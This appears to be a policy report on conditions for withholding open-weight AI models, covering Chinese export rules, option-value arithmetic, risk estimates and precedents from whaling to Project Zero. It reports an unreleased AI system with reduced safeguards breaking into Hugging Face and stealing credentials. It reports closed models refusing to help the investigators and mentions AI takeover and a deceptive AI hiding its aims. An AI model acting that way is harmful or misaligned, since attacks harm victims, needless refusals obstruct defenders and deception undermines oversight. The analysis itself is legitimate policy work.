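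The drawback is that the least careful capable developer sets the standard for everyone. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, a company at 80 whose rival publishes at 20 could drop to 21 and still be the more protective of the two. OpenAI's other requirements make such a drop unlikely, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. A company that wants to publish also has an incentive to conclude that a rival's model matches its own when it doesn't. A clause that relied on general rankings would have led to the release of a model with Fable 5's hacking ability because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could build better web pages.

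Defenders of these clauses can reply that the rival's release did the damage, not the clause. This is true if the rival's model closely matches the withheld one on the dangerous ability and its weights are already public. The rule could include both conditions. The comparison should use tests of the ability that caused the hold, and an announcement of future weights should not count, since the developer may change its mind or its government may block the release.

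### China's draft export licences

The Chinese government has started to consider stopping some releases. On 8 July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. But on 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the same speech.

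On 16 October the ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Exporting the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
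- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's leaders, which a note to the draft defines as a place in the global top ten.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, checked current models against these tests. No released Chinese model appears to have reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. Four models exceed two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is the loosest, because the ranking can be based on general performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft does not say who ranks the models. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters.

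These tests don't track danger very closely. GLM-5.3, the open model that Epoch ranks highest for hacking, comes from Z.ai, and by ChinaTalk's count none of Z.ai's models exceeds two trillion parameters. A successor of the same size would need a licence only if it ranked in some top ten or fell under one of the draft's separate entries on hacking. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), those entries would prohibit exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and require licences for some AI that finds software flaws.

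China's draft export controls are milder on open weights than the headline suggests. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so Kimi K3's weights are unaffected. The difficulty is with unpublished models, for which the government promises streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A ministry spokesperson spoke of immediate clearance upon filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought it unclear what this would mean in practice, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

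If clearance really is automatic, the licence is closer to a notification than to a release condition, because the developer has no requirements to meet. But it would give the ministry advance warning of every large release, and the ministry could later end automatic clearance. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have a reason to rush out their largest models before the rule is final, because weights that are already public stay exempt. The draft could therefore shorten the follower lag for some months.

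Its motives also differ from those behind a readiness condition. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of Chinese intellectual property, and the entries on training data and hacking as state security. The ministry cites the danger of malicious groups attacking critical infrastructure, and wants AI to remain under human control. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS commentary, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. The shift may be limited. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that open release lets Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips by drawing on developers around the world. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, doubts that fear of dissidents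 will lead to a clampdown, because officials are confident that they control the internet at home.

The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the 40 entries as proposals in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) and warned companies not to treat the promised exemptions as being in force. The ministries appear not to have published a final list by late November. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register covered transfers with the ministry beforehand, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases. The announcement doesn't list such releases among the transfers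 that require registration, so a developer about to publish weights has to guess whether to register.

### If the followers wait too

A licence that was more than a formality would lengthen the lag, so American holds would protect for longer. If a Chinese review added two months to a four-month lag, a twelve-month hold would protect for six months instead of four.

An outright bar on publication would matter much more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 in Epoch's table, a level closed models had passed by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a score of 142. By a rough estimate, if gpt-oss had been the best open-weight model left in late May 2026, the lag on Epoch's stricter test would have been about 15 months instead of six, and a twelve-month hold would have provided protection for the full twelve months. Other American models could shorten that lag, especially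 if Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as it promised. So could models from European developers such as Mistral in France.

The protection therefore depends on how soon a capable developer who isn't bound by the condition publishes. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the developers near the frontier today, but if Toner is right about falling costs, the number of countries that would have to join rises every year. An international condition could probably hold back a new ability for a year or two, but it would be much harder to enforce for ten.

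The members would also need to apply the same tests before anyone published. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that two governments can evaluate a foreign model quickly, but that doing so achieves little without an agreement. CAISI and AISI had to use a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and although they published their findings four days before the weights were due, neither had the power to delay the release. China's proposed thresholds could not replace shared tests, since parameter counts and computing totals are poor indicators of whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

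Agreeing on whose defences have to be ready would be harder still. Weights published in one country are available everywhere. If the condition covers only the members' own hospitals and water systems, everyone else bears the risk without a say. If it covers the whole world, the release waits for the least prepared country, which may have no money for the work and no AI developer of its own. The members could pay for those defences, but then somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

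A country that is behind also has less reason to join. Waiting deprives Chinese developers of the overseas users and outside improvements that open release brings, while American companies with closed models would keep selling access. Beijing might well see a joint readiness condition as a way to protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead, which American critics already suspect. The common ground is probably narrower than open weights in general. Both governments say they worry about attacks on critical infrastructure, and China would give up less under a condition limited to models capable of such attacks than under one that covered every model above a certain size.

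An effective agreement among developers would also remove the main practical check on indefinite deferral. At present, if a company withholds its weights for too long, a competitor publishes a comparable model and withholding becomes pointless. A release rule that takes account of rivals can then let the company publish. If the agreement bound every capable developer, no competitor could publish first, and a bar that kept rising would keep the weights private everywhere.

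## Is an open-ended refusal ever the right decision?

An endless wait could be the right result if a model is dangerous enough and society never becomes able to cope with it, though critics treat such a wait as a sign that the readiness condition has gone wrong. The argument for refusing without setting a date starts from the fact that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can never take back published ones.

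### What a year of waiting is worth

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. The OECD describes one version, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's model is dangerous. Publishing a harmless model now is worth 100 units to society, and publishing it a year later is worth 90 because people lose a year's use. Publishing a dangerous model does a net 400 units of harm. These numbers are illustrative.

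| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 | 50 |
| Wait a year, find out, publish only if harmless | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400 | 41 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now has positive expected value, but waiting is worth 31 units more if the developer learns during the year which kind of model it is. That difference is the option value. If the developer learns nothing, waiting loses 9 units.

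Waiting a year can be the better choice even if it might not reveal whether the model is dangerous. Let q be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, this becomes clear during the year. Waiting is then worth 41 + 40q, which beats publishing now if q is above about 23%. In general, if p is the chance of danger, L the loss, B the benefit and c the share of the benefit that a year's delay destroys, waiting is better when p × q × L is greater than c × (1 − p) × B. If hospitals and utilities could halve the damage within the year, waiting would be worth 61 even if nobody learned anything more about the model.

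An open-ended refusal is a series of these decisions, one for each year. With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 400, publishing does more harm than good on average once the chance of danger passes 20%. At 30%, the average loss is 50 units, and it stays there until knowledge or defences improve. An end date before then would force the developer to publish despite the expected harm. The cutoff falls quickly as the possible loss grows. With a loss of 10,000 units, a 1% chance of danger would justify refusing. But if the loss is 400, the chance of danger stays at 10% and nothing is improving, each extra year of refusal wastes the benefit of publishing, and the developer should publish.

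The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how people learn about the risks. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's original argument for postponement assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society learn about AI's risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first. The economist Joshua Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning", in contrast to learning by doing, in which harm shows up only if people use the technology.

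Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning by doing can make early use worthwhile even when use is irreversible. Suppose full use of a technology brings 1 unit of benefit per period and has a 26% chance of also doing 4 units of damage. On average, one period of full use does slightly more harm than good. If people value the next period almost as much as this one, the best choice in his model is still to start with about half of full use, because the experience may show that the rest is safe.

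A developer cannot test a release by publishing half a set of weights, but it can sell access to the closed model and watch what customers try to do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Hosted access therefore lets developers learn something from real use without irreversibly releasing the weights, which strengthens the case for waiting. They learn less this way about what attackers would do with an unfiltered, unmonitored copy.

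### When defence takes years

If AI helped people turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, as Amodei fears, the wait for defences could be very long. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he noted that attackers might need only widely available materials. He compared the defenders' task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Scientists had a working vaccine within a year, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

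Suppose attackers would need six months with the model to mount an attack, and defenders would need five years to prepare for it. Delaying release by 12 months would postpone the attack by a year and leave people almost as exposed when it came. Only withholding the weights until the defences exist would prevent it, and nobody can reliably say when that will be. If each new generation of models also helped attackers get around the previous generation's vaccines, defenders would never catch up, and the readiness condition would serve its purpose by keeping the weights private forever.

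Amodei doesn't go that far, since he wants testing to settle whether biology favours attackers. Tests could settle only part of that question, because they can show whether a model gives real help with weapons but not how long it takes to build vaccine factories.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he estimates killed around 30 million people, by somewhat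 more than 0.1%.

A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so Greenblatt's estimate requires either a chance of about 0.3% or some possibility of pandemics much worse than Covid. He stresses that the number is very uncertain and depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another doubted the whole idea, since terrorists have ignored many easier ways of doing great damage.

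Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they stayed closed, and he doubts that their ordinary benefits are that large. On these grounds alone, he would call the releases harmful.

Greenblatt also thinks that, biology aside, open weights reduce the risk that humans lose control of much more powerful systems later. They let safety researchers outside the big companies retrain models, examine their internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20% of humanity.

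Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. Greenblatt expects open releases to cause 100,000 deaths a year but thinks the benefits are probably larger, because on those figures a year of releases saves lives overall if it prevents more than one in 16,000 of the later deaths from advanced AI. The argument is weak here because nobody can measure so small an effect, and releases might increase those deaths instead. Greenblatt concedes that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. Someone who expected a hundredth as many deaths from advanced AI would need releases to prevent more than one in 160 of them.

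A commenter also objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold large ones and still preserve most of the benefit. Greenblatt agreed that this was quite uncertain but expected researchers to move to bigger models. He said the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

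Greenblatt doesn't campaign for publishing such models, which he says would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in future risk. But he thinks people whose main worry is loss of control shouldn't campaign against it either. He would consider it aggressive for a company to publish one unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He thinks release would probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He expects the biological danger to rise sharply once models can speed up research on new weapons.

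He thinks DNA screening could remove most of the danger from amateurs, but not the danger from models that help with new weapons research. He expects that danger to disappear only with far better biodefence, which might depend on much more capable AI. So even the worst case he describes would end eventually, though nobody could say when.

Greenblatt compares a world with such open models to one without them. If a single company refuses to release its model, the world is safer only until another developer publishes an equivalent.

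### What is lost while the weights stay private

Delaying a release by a year may lose more than the one year of use that the simple model assumes. Users build products on whatever they can get, and researchers write their tools for it, so few may want to switch when the delayed model comes out. The commenter who doubted that safety researchers used large open models named two small ones that they did use, both from Chinese developers. Publishers of open weights can also set technical standards. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documentation.

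Suppose that, because of this, publishing a harmless model a year late is worth 60 units instead of 90. Waiting then beats publishing now only if the year has more than a 90% chance of exposing a dangerous model, up from 23%. But much of that loss falls on the developer and its country, since the users who left have found a good substitute. Attackers probably have one too, so publishing late is also less dangerous than assumed here.

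Keeping a powerful model private has its own dangers. Thieves may break into the company, a government may take control of it, or one failure may hit every customer at once. Commey's main case assumes these dangers cause no harm. When he varies the level of harm, permanent control is the best policy in about 26% of cases at the lowest level and 13% at the highest.

Refusing to release a model's weights can also take tools away from defenders, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacking AI system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Closed models, among them Claude Opus and Fable according to CBS News, blocked the investigation because the attack log was full of real attack commands.

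The security team instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished work in hours that would usually take days. The log and the stolen credentials never left the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue has a business interest in open models, but the refusals were a real obstacle. If every developer had refused to publish capable weights, his team would have had much less to work with.

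The incident still doesn't prove that developers should publish their strongest models. The main attacker was an unreleased OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, so the danger came from a closed laboratory. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines. Commey notes that such a model needn't be public. A developer could give hospitals and emergency responders a private copy, or offer identified investigators a monitored mode with fewer refusals. These options would help large organisations most, because a small firm is unlikely to have a private copy when someone breaks in.

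### Acting after the first moderate harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, would leave open weights alone for now and let governments respond after the first moderate disaster. In August 2026 he argued that the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something happens. He concludes that campaigning for restrictions in advance would probably fail and is worth doing only where the first warning would come too late.

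Hacking doesn't meet that test, in his view. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, after which either defenders will cope or governments will ban open weights, long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism scarier but notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. He expects a small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic before a huge one is possible, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

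His exception is an AI system that turns against people, since a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Even then, he thinks open weights add only limited danger, because closed models are about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone. He also thinks open weights might be the best way for ordinary people to own their AI instead of renting it from a few companies, and that defenders of open weights deserve a chance to show that society can manage the risks.

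Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attempt between the twofold improvement and the thousandfold one. If someone attempts a serious attack once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from twofold to thousandfold, the chance that nobody tries during that year is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. If attempts became three times as common, the chance of no warning would still be about 22%.

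A bigger problem is that a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave the old weights on thousands of computers. His approach is safe only if the models already public by then can't cause the catastrophe, even after users have spent years improving them.

Governments may also react less strongly than he expects. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper describes nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images of real people, including children, as one of the first truly widespread and devastating harms from AI. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders prefer open-source models because they can run them offline with little chance of detection. Governments have mostly responded with laws against the images and have left open weights legal.

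### Which harms justify refusing without a date

Hacking is a weak case for an undated refusal because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, attacks are common enough to give warning, and victims can usually recover. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release with one that gives defenders the new model first, leaving attackers a generation behind. The head start is better for defenders, but its best length is only 12 or 24 rounds, depending on the version of the game. Commey's main case also favours giving defenders early access and then publishing. His best window is about 1.7 years, though he warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

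Some hacking abilities justify a longer hold. If a model can break into industrial equipment that owners can't replace for years, a short head start won't help them. But replacing the equipment is a finite job that inspectors can check, so reviewers should be able to estimate an end date and revise it.

Help with pandemic weapons is the strongest case for an open-ended refusal. The possible loss is enormous, defences may be years behind, and the first successful attack could itself be the disaster. In Commey's simulations, permanent control is best in 2.5% of cases where misuse does the least damage and in 38% where it does the most. Permanent control works best when capable attackers are slow to find substitutes. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities.

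Even here, the developer may not need to withhold everything. It could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and publish the resulting model. Greenblatt guesses that this might cut the risk only to a half or a third of what it was, since determined people could teach the model the missing material. Amodei points to research on training models in separable modules, which might eventually let developers publish a model without its dangerous parts.

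The case is similar for models that could copy themselves, survive without human help or greatly speed up AI research, but the evidence is thinner. Nobody knows what adequate defences would look like, so nobody can set a sensible release date. But as Greenblatt argues, open weights are also useful for studying this danger. Refusal is easier to defend if the developer gives independent safety researchers enough access to do that work.

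Withholding a model indefinitely until society is ready makes little sense when the concern is abusive images, because capable tools are already public and no amount of preparation would make the images acceptable. The condition for release should apply to the model instead, and the developer can meet it by keeping the relevant material out of the training data and testing whether users can restore the ability to produce such images.

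A justified refusal can also stop being justified. Commey proposes that a developer say in advance what would make it reconsider, such as new weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to put promised protections in place. For a biological refusal, foreign weights matter most, because once an equally dangerous model is public, the effort is better spent on vaccines and screening.

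## What happened when other fields made permission wait for readiness?

No AI developer has yet worked through a readiness condition defined in advance, so the best evidence on how such waits end comes from other fields. Governments have made whaling, genetically modified crops and deep-sea mining wait for better science or better rules. A security team at Google has for years done nearly the opposite, publishing details of software flaws on a set date even if the makers have not fixed them. These four cases are too few to show how often a wait becomes permanent, but they show what ended some waits and what failed to end others.

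### Whaling and the review of 1990

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments founded under a 1946 treaty, sets limits on how many whales its members may catch. In 1982, when the size of many whale stocks was uncertain, the members voted to cut the commercial limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coast. According to the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, they would keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice, assess its effects by 1990 at the latest, and then consider setting other limits.

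Only the review had a deadline. The limits were zero for those seasons "and thereafter", so the ban would continue if the members did nothing in 1990. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes can keep it in place.

At the July 1990 meeting, members of the International Whaling Commission changed the dates in the catch tables to those of the next season and kept the catch limits at zero, according to the commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990). Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported a compromise that extended the ban to the following April and seemed to bring its end closer, probably for minke whales first. The ban was still in place in 1998, when members updated the dates again. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) explain that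 this was necessary because nobody had changed the zero limits.

Meanwhile, the scientists did much of what the members had asked for. The Commission's Scientific Committee designed a procedure that calculates a catch limit from estimates of the number of whales and records of past catches. It tested the procedure in computer simulations, some with badly wrong estimates, to check that it would still protect the whales. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the members would not adopt the procedure. They accepted it in 1994 but decided not to use it until they had also agreed on a scheme for inspecting whaling ships and enforcing the limits. They argued about that scheme, including who would pay for it, for more than a decade and acknowledged an impasse in 2006.

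This comes close to what critics of readiness conditions fear, because the members met a scientific condition and then faced a second one, for inspection. The second condition was reasonable. At about the same time, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed well over 100,000 more whales than they had reported, so a limit without inspectors would have done little. But several governments, including Australia's, had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, and no inspection scheme could have satisfied them. They could keep the ban by voting against each proposal, without persuading anyone that whaling was wrong.

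Countries that wanted to keep whaling got around the ban. Under the treaty, a government that objects to a new limit before the deadline is exempt from it. The notes to the *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* list Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union as objectors. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages from 1987 to 1988. Norway and Russia never did, so the ban doesn't bind them, and Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research, then left the Commission in 2019 and restarted commercial whaling in its own waters that July.

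Even so, the ban did most of what its supporters wanted. Commercial whalers now kill hundreds of whales a year, compared with tens of thousands in the 1960s, and Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the International Whaling Commission. But a country that ignores the ban takes only the whales its own ships can catch, whereas a single developer that releases weights despite a hold makes them available to everyone.

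Permission to hunt is also much easier to take back than an open-weight release. The members could have allowed a small catch in one season and returned to zero in the next, yet they have refused for forty years. Reluctance to lift a restriction therefore isn't only a response to irreversibility. Reviewers of open weights would have the same reluctance and a stronger reason for it, because they couldn't recall the weights once released.

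### Genetically modified crops and the halt nobody announced

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had full rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to block a majority for any approval. The European Commission could have approved crops itself when the governments deadlocked, but it didn't.

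Nobody formally adopted this halt, and the EU denied that there was one. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* says the three countries together grew 80% of the world's GM crops. A WTO panel had to infer from officials' conduct whether a moratorium existed. It gave particular weight to the five governments' declaration, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre. The panel concluded that action or inaction by the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals, according to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties.

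The panel (WTO, 2006) found that a general moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up. It concluded that the EU had caused "undue delay", breaking a trade agreement that requires governments to complete their approval procedures promptly. The panel also looked at individual crops and found undue delay in 24 of 27 pending applications, according to USTR, the trade office of the American government, which was a party to the dispute.

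The EU's defeat was narrower than the American account suggests. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* notes that the panel dismissed the complainants' other claims about the general moratorium. The panel treated the halt as a procedural decision, so it did not rule on whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU had to approve any. But it rejected the argument that changing science was enough reason to delay decisions. A regulator could refuse an application on the evidence or approve it with conditions, but it could not leave it unanswered.

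That principle is useful to anyone worried about indefinite deferral, but it did little to end this one. The ruling came three years after the complaint and more than two years after approvals had resumed. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, quoted a reaction that called the interim version "largely of historical interest". The wait ended mainly because the EU wrote the rules the five governments had asked for. The Commission proposed them in 2001, before the complaint, and they took effect in April 2004. The Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import the following month.

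The condition was therefore met, and the wait ended after about five and a half years. The five governments had asked for specific legislation, and the EU was able to pass it. But the new rules didn't settle the underlying disagreement. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had separately banned GM products that the EU had already approved, and the WTO panel found against those bans too. In 2015 the EU let its members prohibit the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half did. As of 2025, EU farmers grew only one GM crop commercially, a maize that the EU had approved in 1998, before the halt.

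Companies and farmers could easily avoid the halt by growing the crops in the Americas. Europe went on importing GM soya for animal feed under an approval from 1996. The halt therefore kept GM plants out of European fields without much affecting their spread elsewhere, which was enough for governments whose main concern was their own countryside.

A single country can't keep out published weights the way it can keep out a crop. Customs officers can test a shipment of maize, and an unapproved crop leaves evidence in the ground, but anyone can copy a model across a border in minutes. The new EU rules also limited approvals to ten years at a time, which is possible because a regulator can take a seed off the market, but nobody can do that with published weights. Trade law obliged the EU to answer companies that had applied for permission, but a private developer that holds back its own model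 has no outside application it must answer.

### Seabed mining and the two-year rule

The International Seabed Authority oversees mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Parts of that floor hold lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. The Authority has been writing regulations for commercial mining for years, and its members broadly agreed that mining should wait for the regulations. Unlike the whaling and GM cases, this one included a clause meant to prevent an indefinite wait.

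The clause, known as the two-year rule, is part of a 1994 agreement on how to apply the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A country that intends to sponsor a mining application can demand that the Authority's Council finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" applications (The Financial Express, 2023). The Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsored the Canadian venture The Metals Company, gave notice on 25 June 2021. The notice took effect on 9 July (*Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining*, 2022), so the Council had until 9 July 2023.

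The Council missed the deadline. Its members disagreed about what the rule then required, particularly whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliged them to approve an application or only to consider it. In a decision that month, the International Seabed Authority (2023) noted that the time had run out and repeated that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. Creamer Media (2023) reported a new target of 2025. A campaigner quoted in Scoop's *The Metals Company Thwarted In Its Rush To Mine The Deep Sea* said the members would draw up another timetable if they weren't ready by then.

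Nauru never tested the default. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which reports on UN talks, wrote that Nauru promised not to sponsor an application before the July session ended, though it still planned to do so soon. By then 21 states wanted a pause or a moratorium. Many cited the lack of scientific knowledge about the seabed, which regulations alone would not fix. The deadline may have hardened some of this opposition by turning a slow technical negotiation into an argument about whether mining was about to begin. It's hard to tell, because interest in the metals and concern about the deep sea were both growing anyway.

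The Council also missed the 2025 target, ending its July session that year without a mining code. The Metals Company had already turned to the United States, which never ratified the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, including for areas beyond national waters, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, changed its rules to let companies seek exploration and mining rights together, and the subsidiary filed a combined application. At that point the Authority still had no code and nobody had begun commercial mining.

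The two-year rule was supposed to discourage the Council from delaying, but it depended on a sponsor willing to use it and a Council willing to honour it. When the company grew tired of waiting, it went to a different government instead of trying to force a decision. A default that takes effect without the reluctant body's approval is stronger than one that still requires it.

Seabed mining resembles open weights more than whaling does in how hard it is to undo. The metal-bearing lumps take millions of years to form, and tracks from small mining tests in the 1970s are still visible. But the damage is local, and a company needs ships, years of investment, and ports and buyers that will accept what it brings up. Governments that object have time to put pressure on any of these. A developer that moves to a country with looser rules can publish weights within an afternoon, and other governments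 then have no physical shipments to block.

### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and reports them to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software. Publishing the details before the vendor releases a fix could help attackers. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors decide when the details came out. Many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Vendors had little reason to hurry because they could always ask for more time.

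The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days and published the details on day 90 if there was still no fix. Vendors complained about awkward timing, for instance when a monthly update was due two days after the deadline, so in February 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors that committed to a fix within it. Between then and July 2025, it handled 1,927 flaws under these rules:

| Result | Flaws | Share |
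|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, among them Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that took 216 days. Schoen (2022) found that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, but warned that the samples were small and the team's targets changed from year to year. Vendors may also put Project Zero's reports ahead of others because they know that it will publish, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly they fix flaws reported without a deadline.

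The deadline has changed several times. In a trial in 2020, the team published everything on day 90 even if the vendor had finished early, hoping that vendors would hurry to leave users time to install the update. Vendors didn't noticeably speed up. In April 2021, Willis (2021) announced that the team would wait 30 days after a fix before publishing, a rule known as "90+30". He called this a slight step back on speed and expected to shorten both periods gradually, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022. That never happened, and "90+30" lasted more than five years, so even a team committed to deadlines found it easier to extend one than to shorten it.

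Google's motives are also open to question. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted that the company benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. He was discussing the team's new practice of announcing within a week that a flaw had been reported (Schneier (2025), *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The team's record gives some reassurance, since it applies the same deadlines to Google. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public tracker listed six flaws that were past their deadlines without a fix, and five of them were in Google's Android or Pixel products. Three flaws from 2025 in a component of Google's Pixel phones had each taken about 200 days to fix.

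On 13 November 2026 the team replaced the policy. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team will now publish each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, with no grace period and no extra month for users to update. The limit is 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team says it made the change because large language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a published fix almost at once. It is also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

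Many of those negotiations were about whether a flaw counted as fixed. A vendor might have repaired the code but not yet shipped the repair to users, or temporarily switched off the affected feature. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect when it publishes, because judging whether a flaw was fixed took too much time and caused too many arguments.

The vendors Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still speeding up their fixes, push them to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, or lead some to stop trying. Project Zero's tracker shows how large the change is. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by early November, 54 took 90 days or less, 36 took 60 or less, and only 19 took 30 or less. The slower vendors were mostly large companies. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*,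 Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero says that volunteer projects fixed every flaw it reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except for one that took 31. The researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects many maintainers to burn out. Anthropic has similarly cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

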